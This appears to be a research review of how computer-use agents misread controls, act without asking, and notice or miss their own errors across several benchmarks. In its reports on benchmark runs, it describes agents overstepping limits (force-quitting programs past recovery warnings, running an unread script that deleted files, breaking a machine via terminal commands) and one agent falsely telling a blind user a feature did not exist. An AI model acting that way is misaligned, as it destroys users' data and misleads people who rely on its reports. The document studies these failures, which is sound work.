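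Some of the ambiguous tasks resemble a misread control. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies the current folder, and the folder holds two scripts. Agents often guessed from the file names and ran one without opening it, and all the files disappeared. A file name, like an icon, suggests what will happen. The agent could have checked by reading the script, which would have changed nothing on the machine. In other tasks, agents overlooked options that were already set, such as permission levels and subscriptions, so they may have been wrong about the state of a control. Shayegani and colleagues don't separate these cases from the rest in their main results.

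The researchers refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably produced the behaviour, so the 80.8 percent figure does not estimate how often agents act blindly in everyday use. The benchmark also has no matching set of ordinary tasks, so it cannot show whether the agents hesitated more on these tasks than on ordinary ones. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

The differences between models are more informative, since every model attempted the same tasks. On the ambiguous requests, the rate ranged from 57 percent for Claude Opus 4 to 90 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a difference of ten tasks out of 30. Prompts helped less than they had helped GPT-5 in the single-screen test. Telling agents to consider safety, feasibility and context lowered the overall average to 65.2 percent, and telling them to pause and reflect before acting lowered it to 61.4 percent.

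Some agents noticed the problem only after they had started acting. When asked to crop a picture to −400 by −500 pixels, an agent would open the image editor, load the picture and select the crop tool before remarking that the dimensions were invalid. Sometimes it then tried another way. If researchers counted doubts expressed at any point in the run, they would classify such an agent as hesitant, even though it expressed no doubt before its first few actions.

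### When there is someone to ask

In those two tests, the agent could stop but had no user to ask. *OSWORLD 2.0* provides a simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which agents can question through an action called ASK_USER. People checked the simulated user's answers in 20 tasks and found them all reasonable.

Only six of the 108 tasks specifically test whether the agent notices that something is missing or wrong and asks. On these six, Claude Opus 4.7 has an average partial score of 52.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has 51.9 and GPT-5.5 has 43.1. Each model fully completed one task. The benchmark paper cites the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as evidence that Claude is better at knowing when to ask. But a gap of 8.9 points across six tasks equals about half of the full score for one task, so a single run could account for it.

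The scores also cover everything else in those tasks. In one, the agent applies for a DS-2019, a document for a US exchange visa. It fills in nine questionnaires and should then notice that the applicant's financial certificate shows $12,000 when the programme costs $18,000. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed, asked the user, checked the corrected certificate and submitted the application. It still lost some credit because of how the scoring program handled the format of an answer. Weaker runs submitted without asking. Readers could not reliably distinguish these two kinds of run by their partial scores, and the designers don't report how many questions agents asked or missed.

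In this case, the doubt was about a document. The agents interpreted the "Submit" button correctly but pressed it too early.

In the same benchmark, agents also forced their way past obstacles in the interface. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of 216 runs, for example by changing system settings or force-quitting programs. In one run, the agent repeatedly killed LibreOffice after an unexpected prompt appeared, ignoring the program's warnings about recovering documents. In another, the agent noted that only about 398 MB of disk space remained, then downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk. A labeller might well count that note as a hesitation, but it didn't change what the agent did.

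*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let people set their own tasks on a cloud computer. Two anonymous agents attempted each task, and the user chose the better agent. The paper analyses 2,201 votes from 1,058 users on 12 agents. The requests averaged about 17 words and often left out details such as where a file was. Every agent could ask the user a question with an action called CALL_USER.

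Wang and colleagues list asking too few clarifying questions among the agents' systematic failings. Agents that worked only through the screen typically guessed at missing details, and the guesses led to further errors. Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Operator were better at asking. The published analysis doesn't include how many runs needed a question or how often the agent asked one in those runs, so the finding that clarification was underused is the researchers' interpretation of the failures rather than a measured rate.

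Here the agent should have doubted the instruction. The analysis lists mistakes with controls, such as clicking on things that aren't clickable, under a separate heading and describes them as happening "even when intent is clear". It doesn't mention whether the agents showed any doubt before those clicks.

### Guessing on difficult screens

Two studies of agents that learn to ask also tested untrained ones, and people sometimes cite the results as evidence of overconfidence. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Kairos*, call the problem "over-execution", meaning that an agent carries on by itself without properly judging how confident it should be. In a pilot, they gave phone agents 350 instructions involving ambiguous requests, unexpected interruptions or obstacles such as pop-ups:

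| Agent | Steps correct | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 18.9% | 0% |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 59.1% | 17% |
| Agent with GPT-4o assisting at every step | 86.7% | 62% |

Cheng and colleagues attribute the low completion rates to over-execution, but the pilot doesn't show this because it didn't measure hesitation. An agent that gets 59 percent of its steps right would complete a four-step task only about 12 percent of the time (0.59⁴) if its errors were independent, however much doubt it expressed. The assisted agent also had help from a stronger model, which could have corrected errors that the weaker agents had no reason to suspect. The pilot does show that help is valuable on hard screens.

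The finished OS-Kairos agent is more relevant because it gives every action a confidence score from 1 to 5 and hands over to a person when the score is too low. It learned to assign these scores from GPT-4o's judgments of another agent's actions. In the training data, most top scores went to routine steps, such as opening an app or tapping the search bar, and scores dropped sharply at difficult steps.

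OS-Kairos's requests for help had a precision of over 70 percent. If precision has its usual meaning, fewer than three in ten requests were unnecessary. If every click had a confidence score, researchers could also compare wrong actions with correct ones, which agents' written doubts rarely allow. They would still need to identify which low-scoring steps involved misread controls, since OS-Kairos also asks for help when an instruction is unclear or a pop-up interrupts.

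The other study, *VeriOS* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), uses 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, desktops and websites. Agents first had to classify each screen as normal or as involving missing information, several options that all fit the request, a fault such as a lost connection, or a sensitive action such as sharing the user's location. Untrained agents got between 46.5 and 61.0 percent right. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 187 screens, 82 of them normal, so an agent that called every screen normal would have scored about 44 percent, only slightly below the weakest agents tested.

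When the agents then chose an action, the 13 untrained models made the right move on 0 to 24 percent of the screens where several options fit, and on 0 to 21 percent of those with missing information. The best of them scored 72 percent on normal screens. The low scores count wrong actions, whether or not the agent was confident. Some of the shortfall is built into the test, because an agent that doesn't ask can only guess when only the user knows which option is right. The missing-information group also seems to contain just 14 screens, so each one changes a model's score by about 7 percentage points.

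In both of those situations, the agent should doubt the instruction. The sensitive actions in *VeriOS* come closest to testing whether agents read controls correctly, because the agent has to see that a particular button has consequences the user may not want. Several untrained models did well on these actions, and GPT-4o was right on 81 percent. But the agent has to read a button correctly to know that it releases the user's location, and only then can it ask whether the user wants to allow that. An agent that had misread the button would never ask.

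### How much could a question fix?

If agents did ask more about their instructions, some failures would disappear. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, estimated how many by running the same OSWorld tasks repeatedly. They rewrote the instructions to spell out what the scoring program would check, without giving the solution away, and compared the results:

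| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Retries, told only that the run failed | Retries, with feedback on what was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

Clarified instructions removed about a quarter of GPT-5's failures and about a tenth of the other two models'. A real user's clarifications might help less, because the rewritten instructions drew on the scoring program. However, some ambiguities become apparent only after the agent has started, and the last two columns cover those. Agents could retry up to five times, and those told by a simulated user what had gone wrong scored 4 to 10 points higher than those told only that they had failed.

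The simulated user offered this feedback unprompted, so the experiment measures how much the information helped, not whether agents would have asked for it. Even with clear instructions, every model failed more than a quarter of its runs. Misread controls could have caused some of these failures, and in those cases asking the user to restate the request would not have helped.

The repeated runs may also reveal uncertainty that agents don't write down. GPT-5, working within a framework called Agent S3, solved about 78 percent of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36 percent all ten times. It therefore had mixed results on about 42 percent of the tasks, though it may have looked equally sure in each attempt.

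Researchers could apply the same idea to a single screen by showing an agent the same email toolbar ten times. If it clicks the folder icon six times and the archive icon four times, its choice was close to even, however confident each written explanation sounds. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared whole runs rather than single clicks. They found that purely cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three attempts from 61.2 to 55.7 percent. GPT-5's share fell by less, and Kimi's hardly changed.

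### The case for not asking

An agent that acts without asking is not necessarily careless. Questions take up the user's time, and many wrong clicks are easy to reverse. A rough rule is to ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the agent has misread the control, *L* is the time lost if it has, and *c* is the time the question takes. In an invented case, the agent has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and a question costs the user 20 seconds. If the mistake would put an email in the wrong folder and take 40 seconds to undo, the expected loss is 2 seconds, and the agent should go ahead. If it would send a half-written email to a client and take half an hour to put right, the expected loss is 90 seconds, and the agent should ask.

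The rule fails when an agent has confidently misread a control, because the agent will put *p* near zero and even a serious mistake won't seem worth a question. The rule also assumes that the user knows the answer. Only the user knows which file they meant, but they may know no more than the agent about what an unlabelled icon does. Hovering over the icon or opening the menu is usually the quickest way to find out, so an agent that explores like this could sensibly ask few questions about controls.

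In the real-user study, agents that asked one or two questions had higher win rates than those that asked none or many. This may partly reflect which agents asked, since Claude Sonnet 4 was good at asking and also ranked first. In runs with many questions, the agent may also have already been in trouble. When both agents succeeded, users showed no consistent preference for the faster one or the one that took fewer steps. But they judged from recorded replays, and people waiting for an agent to finish a task for them may care more about speed.

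Users also tended to forgive mistakes that the agent noticed and corrected, and sometimes preferred such an agent even when it didn't finish the task. That favours acting first where the damage is reversible. Exceptions in BLIND-ACT include the script that deleted a folder's contents and some agents that tried to create an impossible 20,000 GB swap partition, switched to terminal commands when the graphical tool didn't allow it, and left the machine unable to start.

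Asking can save steps. On real phones, OS-Kairos with a person available to help completed 70 percent of 50 tasks in 265 steps, while OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, the model it was built from, completed 26 percent in 359 steps. A person needed 229 steps. When GPT-4o answered the requests for help instead of a person, OS-Kairos completed only 32 percent, so the benefit depended heavily on who replied. The step counts do not include the helper's time. Success kept rising as Cheng and colleagues made the agent readier to ask, which is to be expected when a test does not penalize questions, and they acknowledge that help at every step would be impractical.

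Too much caution reduces the amount of work an agent completes. When Huang and colleagues applied their push towards stopping to every instruction, rather than only to apparent conflicts, the share of feasible instructions that UI-TARS-1.5-7B handled correctly fell from 77 to 29 percent. Answers can also distract an agent that didn't need them. Wu and colleagues added correct questions and answers to the prompts of untrained models, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success on normal screens fell from 38 to 30 percent. The larger models' success barely fell, so the problem is probably temporary.

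Finally, an agent may proceed without asking because its developer told it to. Any agent that obeyed a prompt to finish the job without questions would have a high no-hesitation fraction, however uncertain it was. In the prompting experiments, GPT-5 went from almost never stopping to stopping at nearly half of the conflicts when a few sentences in the prompt invited it to check first. The no-hesitation fraction therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a fair comparison of two agents would require giving both the same instructions about when to ask.

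## Why do agents act on a wrong reading instead of exploring the interface?

A prompt that forbids questions explains why an agent doesn't ask the user, but the agent could still open a menu or read a tooltip before it clicks. Researchers have several explanations for why agents often skip that step. Some rest on experiments that changed the interface and compared the results. Others rest on people's judgments of what went wrong in failed runs, which are weaker evidence of a cause.

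### Remembered procedures and defaults

Like people who know Word well, agents seem to go straight to the usual tab for a command without reading the others, even when the button they need is already on the screen. The most detailed evidence comes from *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a three-week study of eight blind people using an agent on their own Windows computers.

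Participants operated a GPT-5-based agent through OLLA, a program designed to work with screen readers, and gave it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, including Word, Excel and Zoom. The researchers later reran every command with four other models in freshly opened applications. All five models received a screenshot and the accessibility tree at each step, so they usually had a control's name as well as its picture.

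GPT-5 completed 52.5 percent of the commands, and the other models completed between 37.9 and 48.5 percent. Four annotators first did each task themselves to work out the necessary steps, then gave each unsuccessful run every failure label that applied. Their agreement was 0.84 on a measure that corrects for chance, as kappa does.

In one run, the user asked for a comment in Word. The comment button was visible under the Home tab, but the agent went to the Review tab, the route in Microsoft's documentation. The annotators labelled this as reliance on a learned procedure. In another run, the user asked for a 3D pie chart. The menu offered flat and 3D versions, and the agent took the first pie chart on the list, which was flat. The annotators labelled this as falling back on a default.

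The table gives the counts for four of the labels. The last two columns divide them by the number of commands, because the weaker models had more failures to share out:

| Label | GPT-5, share of its 597 unsuccessful runs | GPT-5, per 100 commands | Other four models, per 100 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action that didn't fit the screen | 147 (24.6%) | 11.7 | 12.8 |
| Missed a control behind a menu or dialog | 128 (21.4%) | 10.2 | 11.8 |
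| Followed a learned procedure | 102 (17.1%) | 8.1 | 4.6 |
| Fell back on a default | 68 (11.4%) | 5.4 | 3.2 |

GPT-5, the best of the five models, made the first two kinds of error slightly less often than the others, as expected. But it followed learned procedures and defaults more often. If poor visual perception caused those errors, the weaker models should have made more of them. A model that knows more about Word may have learned more procedures to fall back on. However, the test conditions differed, since GPT-5 worked on the participants' own computers and the other models worked in fresh copies of the applications.

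Kodandaram and colleagues inferred these causes from the runs and did not test them. An agent that goes to the Review tab may be following a remembered route, or it may have failed to notice the button under Home. They also don't explain why the documented route failed. In another run, the agent made the opposite mistake. The user wanted to password-protect a document, and the agent looked under Home for a control that was under Review. The researchers cite this as an example of an action that didn't fit the screen, but the agent could equally have been following a misremembered procedure.

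The pie chart case is ambiguous too. The agent may have misread the control, mistaking the flat chart's icon for the 3D one, or it may have read the icon correctly but forgotten that the user wanted 3D or decided that any pie chart would do.

The closest thing to an experiment on habit is the phone study in which agents did worse on the same tasks in different apps, but those apps may also have been harder. A cleaner test would be to move one familiar button, change nothing else, and count how often the agent clicked where the button used to be.

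Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible theoretical explanation in their position paper *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, which applies cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, to AI agents. They argue that agents trained on demonstrations learn a sequence of actions without learning how the interface behaves, so they can't recover when it changes. Training mainly on clean, successful runs would make this worse by giving agents few examples of checking. The paper proposes that agents treat what they remember as a hypothesis and try a low-stakes action before a consequential one.

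Kodandaram and colleagues didn't label whether the agent expressed doubt, so their counts don't show how many of the 102 learned-procedure errors it made without hesitation. They do observe that many failures occurred when the agent carried on instead of pausing or asking for clarification. OLLA saved a short rationale with every action, and the researchers have released the runs, so others could count the errors made without hesitation.

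### Controls behind menus and dialogs

An agent can also go wrong because the control it needs isn't visible yet. In the same study, agents could set Word's margins to "Narrow", which appears as soon as the Margins menu opens, but they often failed to set custom margins, which requires opening a dialog and filling in several fields. When asked for a 15 by 15 table, agents stopped at the edge of the grid that Word displays, although a separate option allows larger tables.

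Some of these agents settled for "Normal" or "Narrow" margins, so agents may sometimes fall back on a default after failing to find the right control. Another agent confidently told the user that Word had no option for custom margins. This was false, and a blind user would have trouble checking it.

*GUI vs. CLI* found a similar problem among stronger agents. The best screen-only agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1 percent of the 440 tasks, which cover 18 desktop applications. Annotators attributed 31 of the 80 failed runs they labelled to problems with navigation and finding controls. This category includes agents that couldn't find a menu, tab, dialog or hidden setting, and agents that found one but acted on the wrong control. In one run, the agent had to blur the user's background in Zoom, but the settings file still had virtual backgrounds turned off at the end.

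If these agents failed because they didn't know where the controls were, directions should have helped. The researchers tested this by adding directions to the instructions for 176 tasks. For example, one task asked for three named audio tracks in the sound editor Audacity. The researchers added directions to open the Tracks menu and choose "Add New" and then "Mono Track", along with steps for renaming each track.

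Directions made GPT-5.4 about a fifth faster, cutting the average time per task from 397 to 315 seconds. But its success rate rose only from 59.7 to 60.2 percent, a net gain of one task. If its 71 failures without directions had the same mix of causes as the sample, about 27 of them involved trouble finding controls. Directions may have fixed several of these failures and caused others, but they didn't fix most of the 27.

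This is better evidence than the labels, because only the instructions changed. It suggests that GPT-5.4 did explore when it had no directions, and that searching mostly slowed it down. Many of its "control discovery" failures must then have had another cause, such as picking the wrong item in the right menu or losing track of a dialog. The researchers warn that the two categories overlap, since an agent may miss a menu because it doesn't know the procedure, or fail to finish the procedure because it never finds the menu.

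The result may not apply to weaker agents. In the 2025 error study, the agents trained on recorded desktop work didn't know how to use some spreadsheet functions, so written directions could have helped them more.

### Missing and misleading cues

In the cases so far, the cue that should have corrected the agent was on the screen or one menu away, but sometimes the agent never receives it. *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (Gao, 2026) distinguishes between what a web page paints and what it declares. A designer can paint a box that looks like a button while the page's code declares it as ordinary text, and an agent reading the accessibility tree would find only the text.

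Gao built Affora, a set of interface components and design rules that keep the two in agreement, and ran controlled tests of what agents need. The first test used the same tasks to compare plain HTML with eight popular component libraries across 60 kinds of component, such as sliders, date pickers and drop-down menus. A mid-range model completed 91 percent of the tasks with plain HTML and between 68 and 87 percent with the libraries.

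The failures clustered around choices that appeared only after a click, controls whose type or state was hard to determine, and results that left little trace in the page's code. Gao then repaired a set of components in stages. Correcting the declared types and names raised success from 43 to 67 percent, and also exposing the available choices and current state raised it to 90 percent. Since the repairs changed the interface and not the model, they show that missing information caused many of these failures.

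Making controls look more like controls had no clear effect. Gao varied their appearance in five steps, from designs that contradicted the usual conventions to designs that reinforced them, and success stayed between 98.7 and 99.8 percent with no steady trend. But scores that high leave little room for improvement, and the agent received screenshots with the controls already marked, so it never had to work out what it could click. Most of the strongest agents do have to work that out, so appearance could matter much more for them.

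One comparison bears directly on exploration. On an administration website called shadcn-admin, Gao sorted the tasks by where the target was and then compared the original site with a version that followed Affora's rules:

| Where the target was on the original site | Original site | Affora version |
|---|---|---|
| Already visible | 82 of 88 (93%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Hidden behind a label that suggested it | 70 of 89 (79%) | 66 of 89 (74%) |
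| Hidden behind a label that didn't suggest it | 16 of 71 (23%) | 46 of 72 (64%) |

Agents usually reached a hidden target when the label gave them a reason to look there. Without that hint, they failed more than three quarters of the time, and the redesign helped only in these cases. Agents seem to open a menu when they expect to find something inside, but seldom just to see what is there. However, the counts cover only completed tasks, so they don't rule out that some agents searched widely and gave up.

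The pattern also didn't hold everywhere. On a second site, Ant Design Pro, agents completed 12 of 18 attempts when the label gave no hint and none of 79 when it gave one. On two further sites, the redesign made almost no difference.

Other tests confirm that agents can depend heavily on a single cue. When Gao removed one from a copy of an online shop, successes fell from 33 to 16 out of 216, and restoring it brought them back to 34. WebShop, a simulated store, hid its radio buttons, the controls for choosing one option from several. Exposing them raised successes from 9 to 80 out of 117. Until then the agent had not received these controls, so more caution would not have helped it read them.

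All these tests used small and mid-range models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, set to low reasoning. Gao designed both Affora and the tests, and added the radio button rule only after seeing agents fail on WebShop. The before-and-after comparisons are good evidence that missing cues can cause failures, but the gains may not be the same size for stronger agents.

A false cue can be worse than a missing one. In one test, the web consultancy MERJ gave two buttons misleading ARIA labels. These labels are names in a page's code, intended for screen readers, that browsers pass on through the accessibility tree. The task was to save a document, but one agent clicked "Cancel" first in all 25 runs (Zecchini, 2026, *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*).

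Agents have good reason to rely on such labels. OpenAI's guidance for website owners, quoted in Roselli's *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO* (2025), says that the ChatGPT Atlas browser uses them to interpret pages. web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites* describes the accessibility tree as a "high-fidelity map" for agents, although in MERJ's test the tree was wrong.

The 25 clicks don't show whether the agent had only the labels or could also see the word "Cancel" on the button. If it had only the labels, it read its input correctly and had no reason to doubt it. If it could also see the word, the mismatch should have made it stop and check.

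A result of 25 out of 25 means this agent chose wrongly almost every time in this set-up. If the runs were independent, an agent that chose wrongly less than about 89 percent of the time would produce such a streak less than one time in 20. But the result concerns one agent in one of MERJ's 100 purpose-built tests, and MERJ had reason to lead with a striking case because it promotes its own monitoring method. Zecchini also warns that agents change quickly, so one that failed a test in December may pass it today.

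### When the screen changes first

An agent can read every control correctly and still click the wrong thing. With the moving pop-up in *OSWORLD 2.0*, the close button was no longer where the screenshot showed it by the time the agent clicked.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, studied this with five small tasks. In one, a banner appears and moves a button. In three others, the agent has to click a moving balloon, type a security code before it expires, or click a notification before it disappears. In the fifth, a trading signal reverses while the agent is deciding.

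To separate bad timing from bad reading, the researchers ran the tasks under different conditions. The screen stayed still until the agent acted in "Paused" and kept changing in "Live". Only agents that could already do a task in Paused took part in the timing tests, so they could evidently read the task's controls.

On the notification task, an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in every Paused trial and failed in every Live one. It chose the right target each time, but it took 5.3 seconds to respond and the notification lasted 4 seconds. On the balloon task, the same model responded before the deadline, but its success rate still fell from 100 percent to zero because it clicked where the balloon had been.

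Chen and Wang also tested what the agent should do when the screen changes before it acts. It could keep its original action, start again from a newer screenshot, or update only the click position or the typed code without another call to the model. Each figure is the number of successes in 100 Live trials with Qwen3.8-27B:

| What changed | Keep the action | Start again | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
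| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Security code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner moves the button once | 0 | not reported | 100 |

With the slow balloon, thinking again turned certain success into certain failure because it more than doubled the response time while the balloon kept moving. A second look therefore helps when the screen is still but can do harm when it is changing. An agent that hesitated over every click would do badly here even if all its doubts were reasonable.

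Updating the click position works only if the agent's intended target is still the same. When the trading signal reversed, the right action changed, so the agent had to decide again.

These experiments show that a stale screenshot alone can cause a wrong click, because the model and the task were the same in both conditions. They don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work, where menus and dialogs mostly stay in place. The updates were also specific to each task, so the perfect scores in the last column show what is possible under favourable conditions.

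Stale screenshots also make failed runs harder to label. An annotator who sees the banner in place and the click beside the button could easily conclude that the agent aimed badly or confused two controls. The annotator could identify the cause by comparing when the agent took its screenshot with when the click arrived, but may not be able to from screenshots and written reasoning alone.

### Is "Confirm Delete" just another button?

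In the same position paper on cybernetics, Wang and colleagues argue that agents don't slow down before consequential clicks. They describe a failure called "irreversibility blindness", in which an agent needs no more confidence to click "Confirm Delete" than to click "Next". Even an agent that rarely explores could do little harm if it slowed down before such clicks.

Such an agent considers how likely it is to have misread a control but not how much harm the mistake would do, and the previous section's rule for when to ask depends on both. If it is equally likely to be wrong about both buttons, it clicks one as readily as the other, even though one mistake would only cause a short delay and the other would lose a file.

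Wang and colleagues derive this claim from the general principle that a reliable agent must monitor its own reasoning as well as the world. They don't report a measured rate for it. The available tests are closely related to the claim but don't settle it.

Some of this evidence favours the claim. Northeastern University's *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online* describes tests on websites built to manipulate their visitors, where agents automatically agreed to terms and conditions or privacy policies. In BLIND-ACT, agents often ran a script without opening it, and the script deleted a folder's contents. But neither test compared a risky button with a harmless one, so the agents may have been equally careless with both or slightly more careful with the risky one.

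*VeriOS* reports contrary evidence. GPT-4o did well on the paper's sensitive actions, so at least one model could often recognise a button with serious consequences. But the test gave agents the option of asking and scored them on using it. An agent in the middle of a long task might recognise the same button and click it anyway.

Gao lists marking destructive actions among Affora's design rules, but classes the evidence for it as "observed" rather than "measured". Gao did test extra confirmation steps and found they added to the agents' work. Those tests measured task completion and effort, not whether confirmation prevented damage, so they don't show that a "Confirm Delete" dialog is useless.

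The participants in Kodandaram and colleagues' study of blind users clearly wanted the agent to check with them first. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." An agent can do that only if it can tell which clicks are important.

A direct test would be fairly simple to build. Researchers could show agents pairs of dialogs with the same layout and ambiguous wording, where confirming one dialog deletes a file permanently and confirming the other moves it to a folder from which the user can restore it. If agents opened the help text or asked a question equally often in both dialogs, Wang and colleagues would be right. If agents checked more often before the permanent deletion, the claim would be too strong, and the size of the difference would show how much they took the risk into account.

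## Do agents notice a wrong action after taking it?

An agent that clicks without checking does little harm if it notices the mistake in the next screenshot and undoes it. On ordinary desktop tasks, agents correct about half of their errors. They seldom correct the errors that cause a run to fail, many of which leave the screen looking normal.

### Errors that agents correct

Most failure analyses start from failed runs, so they miss many of the mistakes that agents correct. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, labelled the errors in 1,259 recorded runs, including successful ones. Agents corrected 659 of 1,202 errors on OSWorld tasks (55 percent) and 66 of 201 on web tasks (33 percent). The median correction took two steps on OSWorld and three on the web. When an agent visibly recognised an error, it usually did so about one step after making it.

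In one run, an agent searching for flights selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

In 172 of the 725 corrected cases, the agent got back on course without any sign of having recognised the error. Correcting only some errors helped little. Agents completed 60 percent of the tasks in which they corrected every error, 18 percent of those in which they corrected some, and 21 percent of those in which they corrected none.

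Newer models may be better at correcting their errors. Duan and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 46 percent of its OSWorld errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66 percent. But they don't say how many of the errors involved misread controls, and their annotators could easily have missed errors that left no trace on the screen.

### Errors that ruin a run

Hu and colleagues studied the errors that agents did not correct. Their benchmark, OS-RecoveryEval, uses 184 long tasks on a simulated personal computer with apps for everyday jobs such as banking, email and shopping. Six models attempted every task three times. For each model, the researchers kept only the tasks it failed all three times, and used its best-scoring attempt at each. This left 619 failed runs, which are harder cases than a random sample of failures would be.

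Ten graduate students located the root-cause step in each run. The researchers repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, replayed the run to a point 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause, and let the same model continue. Some runs were too short for the later points, or the error had already become apparent by then, which left 2,250 starting points. The model continued from each one three times: once without a hint, once after a warning that an earlier step contained an error, and once after being told the error's step, app and type.

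The students sorted the root causes into 12 types:

| Category | Types of error, as shares of the 619 failures | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Action with no useful effect 12.6%, misjudged progress 9.7%, misread state of a page or program 8.0%, missed or misread detail 5.8% | 36.1% |
| Termination | Ran out of steps 12.7%, stopped too early 10.8% | 23.5% |
| Planning | Invented data 9.1%, wrong scope 8.1%, misunderstood the goal 3.9% | 21.2% |
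| Execution | Chose a control with the wrong function 7.3%, missed the target 6.0%, typed the wrong text or value 5.8% | 19.1% |

Choosing a control with the wrong function is the error type closest to misreading a control. It falls under execution rather than perception and accounts for about 45 runs. Some perception errors also involve controls, since an agent can misread whether a setting is on or what a field contains. But much of the perception category concerns other things, such as how much of the task remains.

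Misread states, misread details and wrongly chosen controls, which together come close to this report's definition of a perception error, account for 21 percent of failures. *CUADebug* reports 18 to 21 percent under a similar definition, although its tasks and models were different. Misread controls alone probably account for between 7 and 21 percent. The share could be lower if some agents understood the control and chose it anyway, or higher if many of the actions without useful effect began with a misreading.

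### Why a misread control can stay hidden

In the earlier email example, the user wants a message moved to a folder. If the agent misses the folder icon and clicks on blank space, the message stays where it was, and the next screenshot shows that nothing happened. If the agent mistakes the archive icon for the folder icon, the message leaves the inbox as the agent expects, so the new screen seems to confirm that it clicked the right icon.

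Hu and colleagues describe an agent that tried to type a post on a simulated professional network when the text box wasn't active. The text went into Firefox's search bar and the post remained empty. The agent could see this immediately, but it made the same mistake once more.

In the other case, the agent had to create five events with invitees in HooliCalendar, a shared web calendar. It instead created five events in the computer's own Calendar app. The clicks all landed where the agent aimed, and the events appeared on the screen, but nobody received an invitation.

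Whether an agent notices a wrong action depends on what the action does next. A click that hits the archive icon instead of the folder icon is just as hard to notice as a misreading, but misreading a button is easy to notice when the button opens an unexpected page.

The perception, planning and termination errors took a median of 17 steps to become apparent, and 60 percent became apparent only at the final step. Termination errors, which could account for up to half of that 60 percent, raise the figure because running out of steps or stopping too early shows up at the end.

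Agents recovered most often from execution errors. When they continued immediately after the root cause without a hint, they recovered from about 28 percent of execution errors, roughly 6 percent of perception errors and no planning errors. Execution errors accounted for 33 of the 48 recoveries. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the immediate visual traces left by missed clicks and typing mistakes. That explanation is plausible and fits the two cases, but the counts don't show that agents recover more often from missed clicks than from misread controls. Wrongly chosen controls make up more than a third of the execution category, and Hu and colleagues don't report recovery for them separately.

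### How often agents notice

The next table gives the results without hints. An agent "flagged" the error if it wrote at any point in its continuation that something had gone wrong earlier, and "recovered" if it then completed the whole task.

| Model | Starting points | Flagged the error | Recovered | Success on the same tasks from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 37.7% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
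| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 33.1% | 23.7% | 68.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 30.9% | 12.0% | 66.9% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 28.1% | 4.6% | 18.1% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 20.2% | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 19.8% | 0.4% | 9.2% |

In more than 60% of its continuations, even GPT 5.5 mentioned no earlier problem. Its success rate from a clean start was 80 percentage points higher than OpenCUA-72B's, but it flagged errors only 17.5 points more often. The gap in flagging might be wider if both models had faced the same errors, because GPT 5.5 failed only 27 tasks three times in a row, and those were probably unusually hard. The small difference in recovery between GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 means little, because those models also faced different errors and the comparison is based on only 15 and 33 recoveries.

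When agents did flag an error, they were often slow. In continuations that began immediately after the root cause, the average delay ranged from 9 steps for GPT 5.5 to 42 for EvoCUA-32B.

Agents can also notice an error and still fail to repair it. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 1,216 replayed errors from OSWorld, at most five steps after the root cause. GPT 5.1 recognised the error in its first response in 34 percent of cases, and in 35 percent when a separate model chose its click coordinates. Yet the separate model raised its recovery rate immediately after the error from 23 to 56 percent. Since recognition barely changed, many of the failed recoveries must have come from trouble carrying out the repair.

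Awareness in that test ranged from 6 percent for GUI-Owl-7B to 65 percent for Qwen3-VL-Plus. The top score is well above any in OS-RecoveryEval, perhaps because the errors were more recent and the tasks shorter. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models.

### What a hint changes

Taken together, GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 recovered 18 percent of the time without a hint, 24 percent when warned that there was an error, and 37 percent when told where it was. These models evidently had more trouble finding the error than accepting that there was one, but even with its location they failed to recover most of the time.

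The effect of a warning depended on the type of error. A warning immediately after the root cause added 15 recoveries across all six models. Thirteen were from perception errors, roughly doubling recoveries from that type. Many of these agents could apparently find the misreading when they had a reason to look again. Also giving the error's location added another 23 recoveries, 19 of them from planning errors.

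The number of recoveries from execution errors stayed at 33 with either hint. This is surprising for wrongly chosen controls, since one might expect an agent to do better once told that it had opened the wrong calendar. Weaker models may have been unable to finish the task even with that information. Each continuation ran only once, so some of the differences between hints are due to chance.

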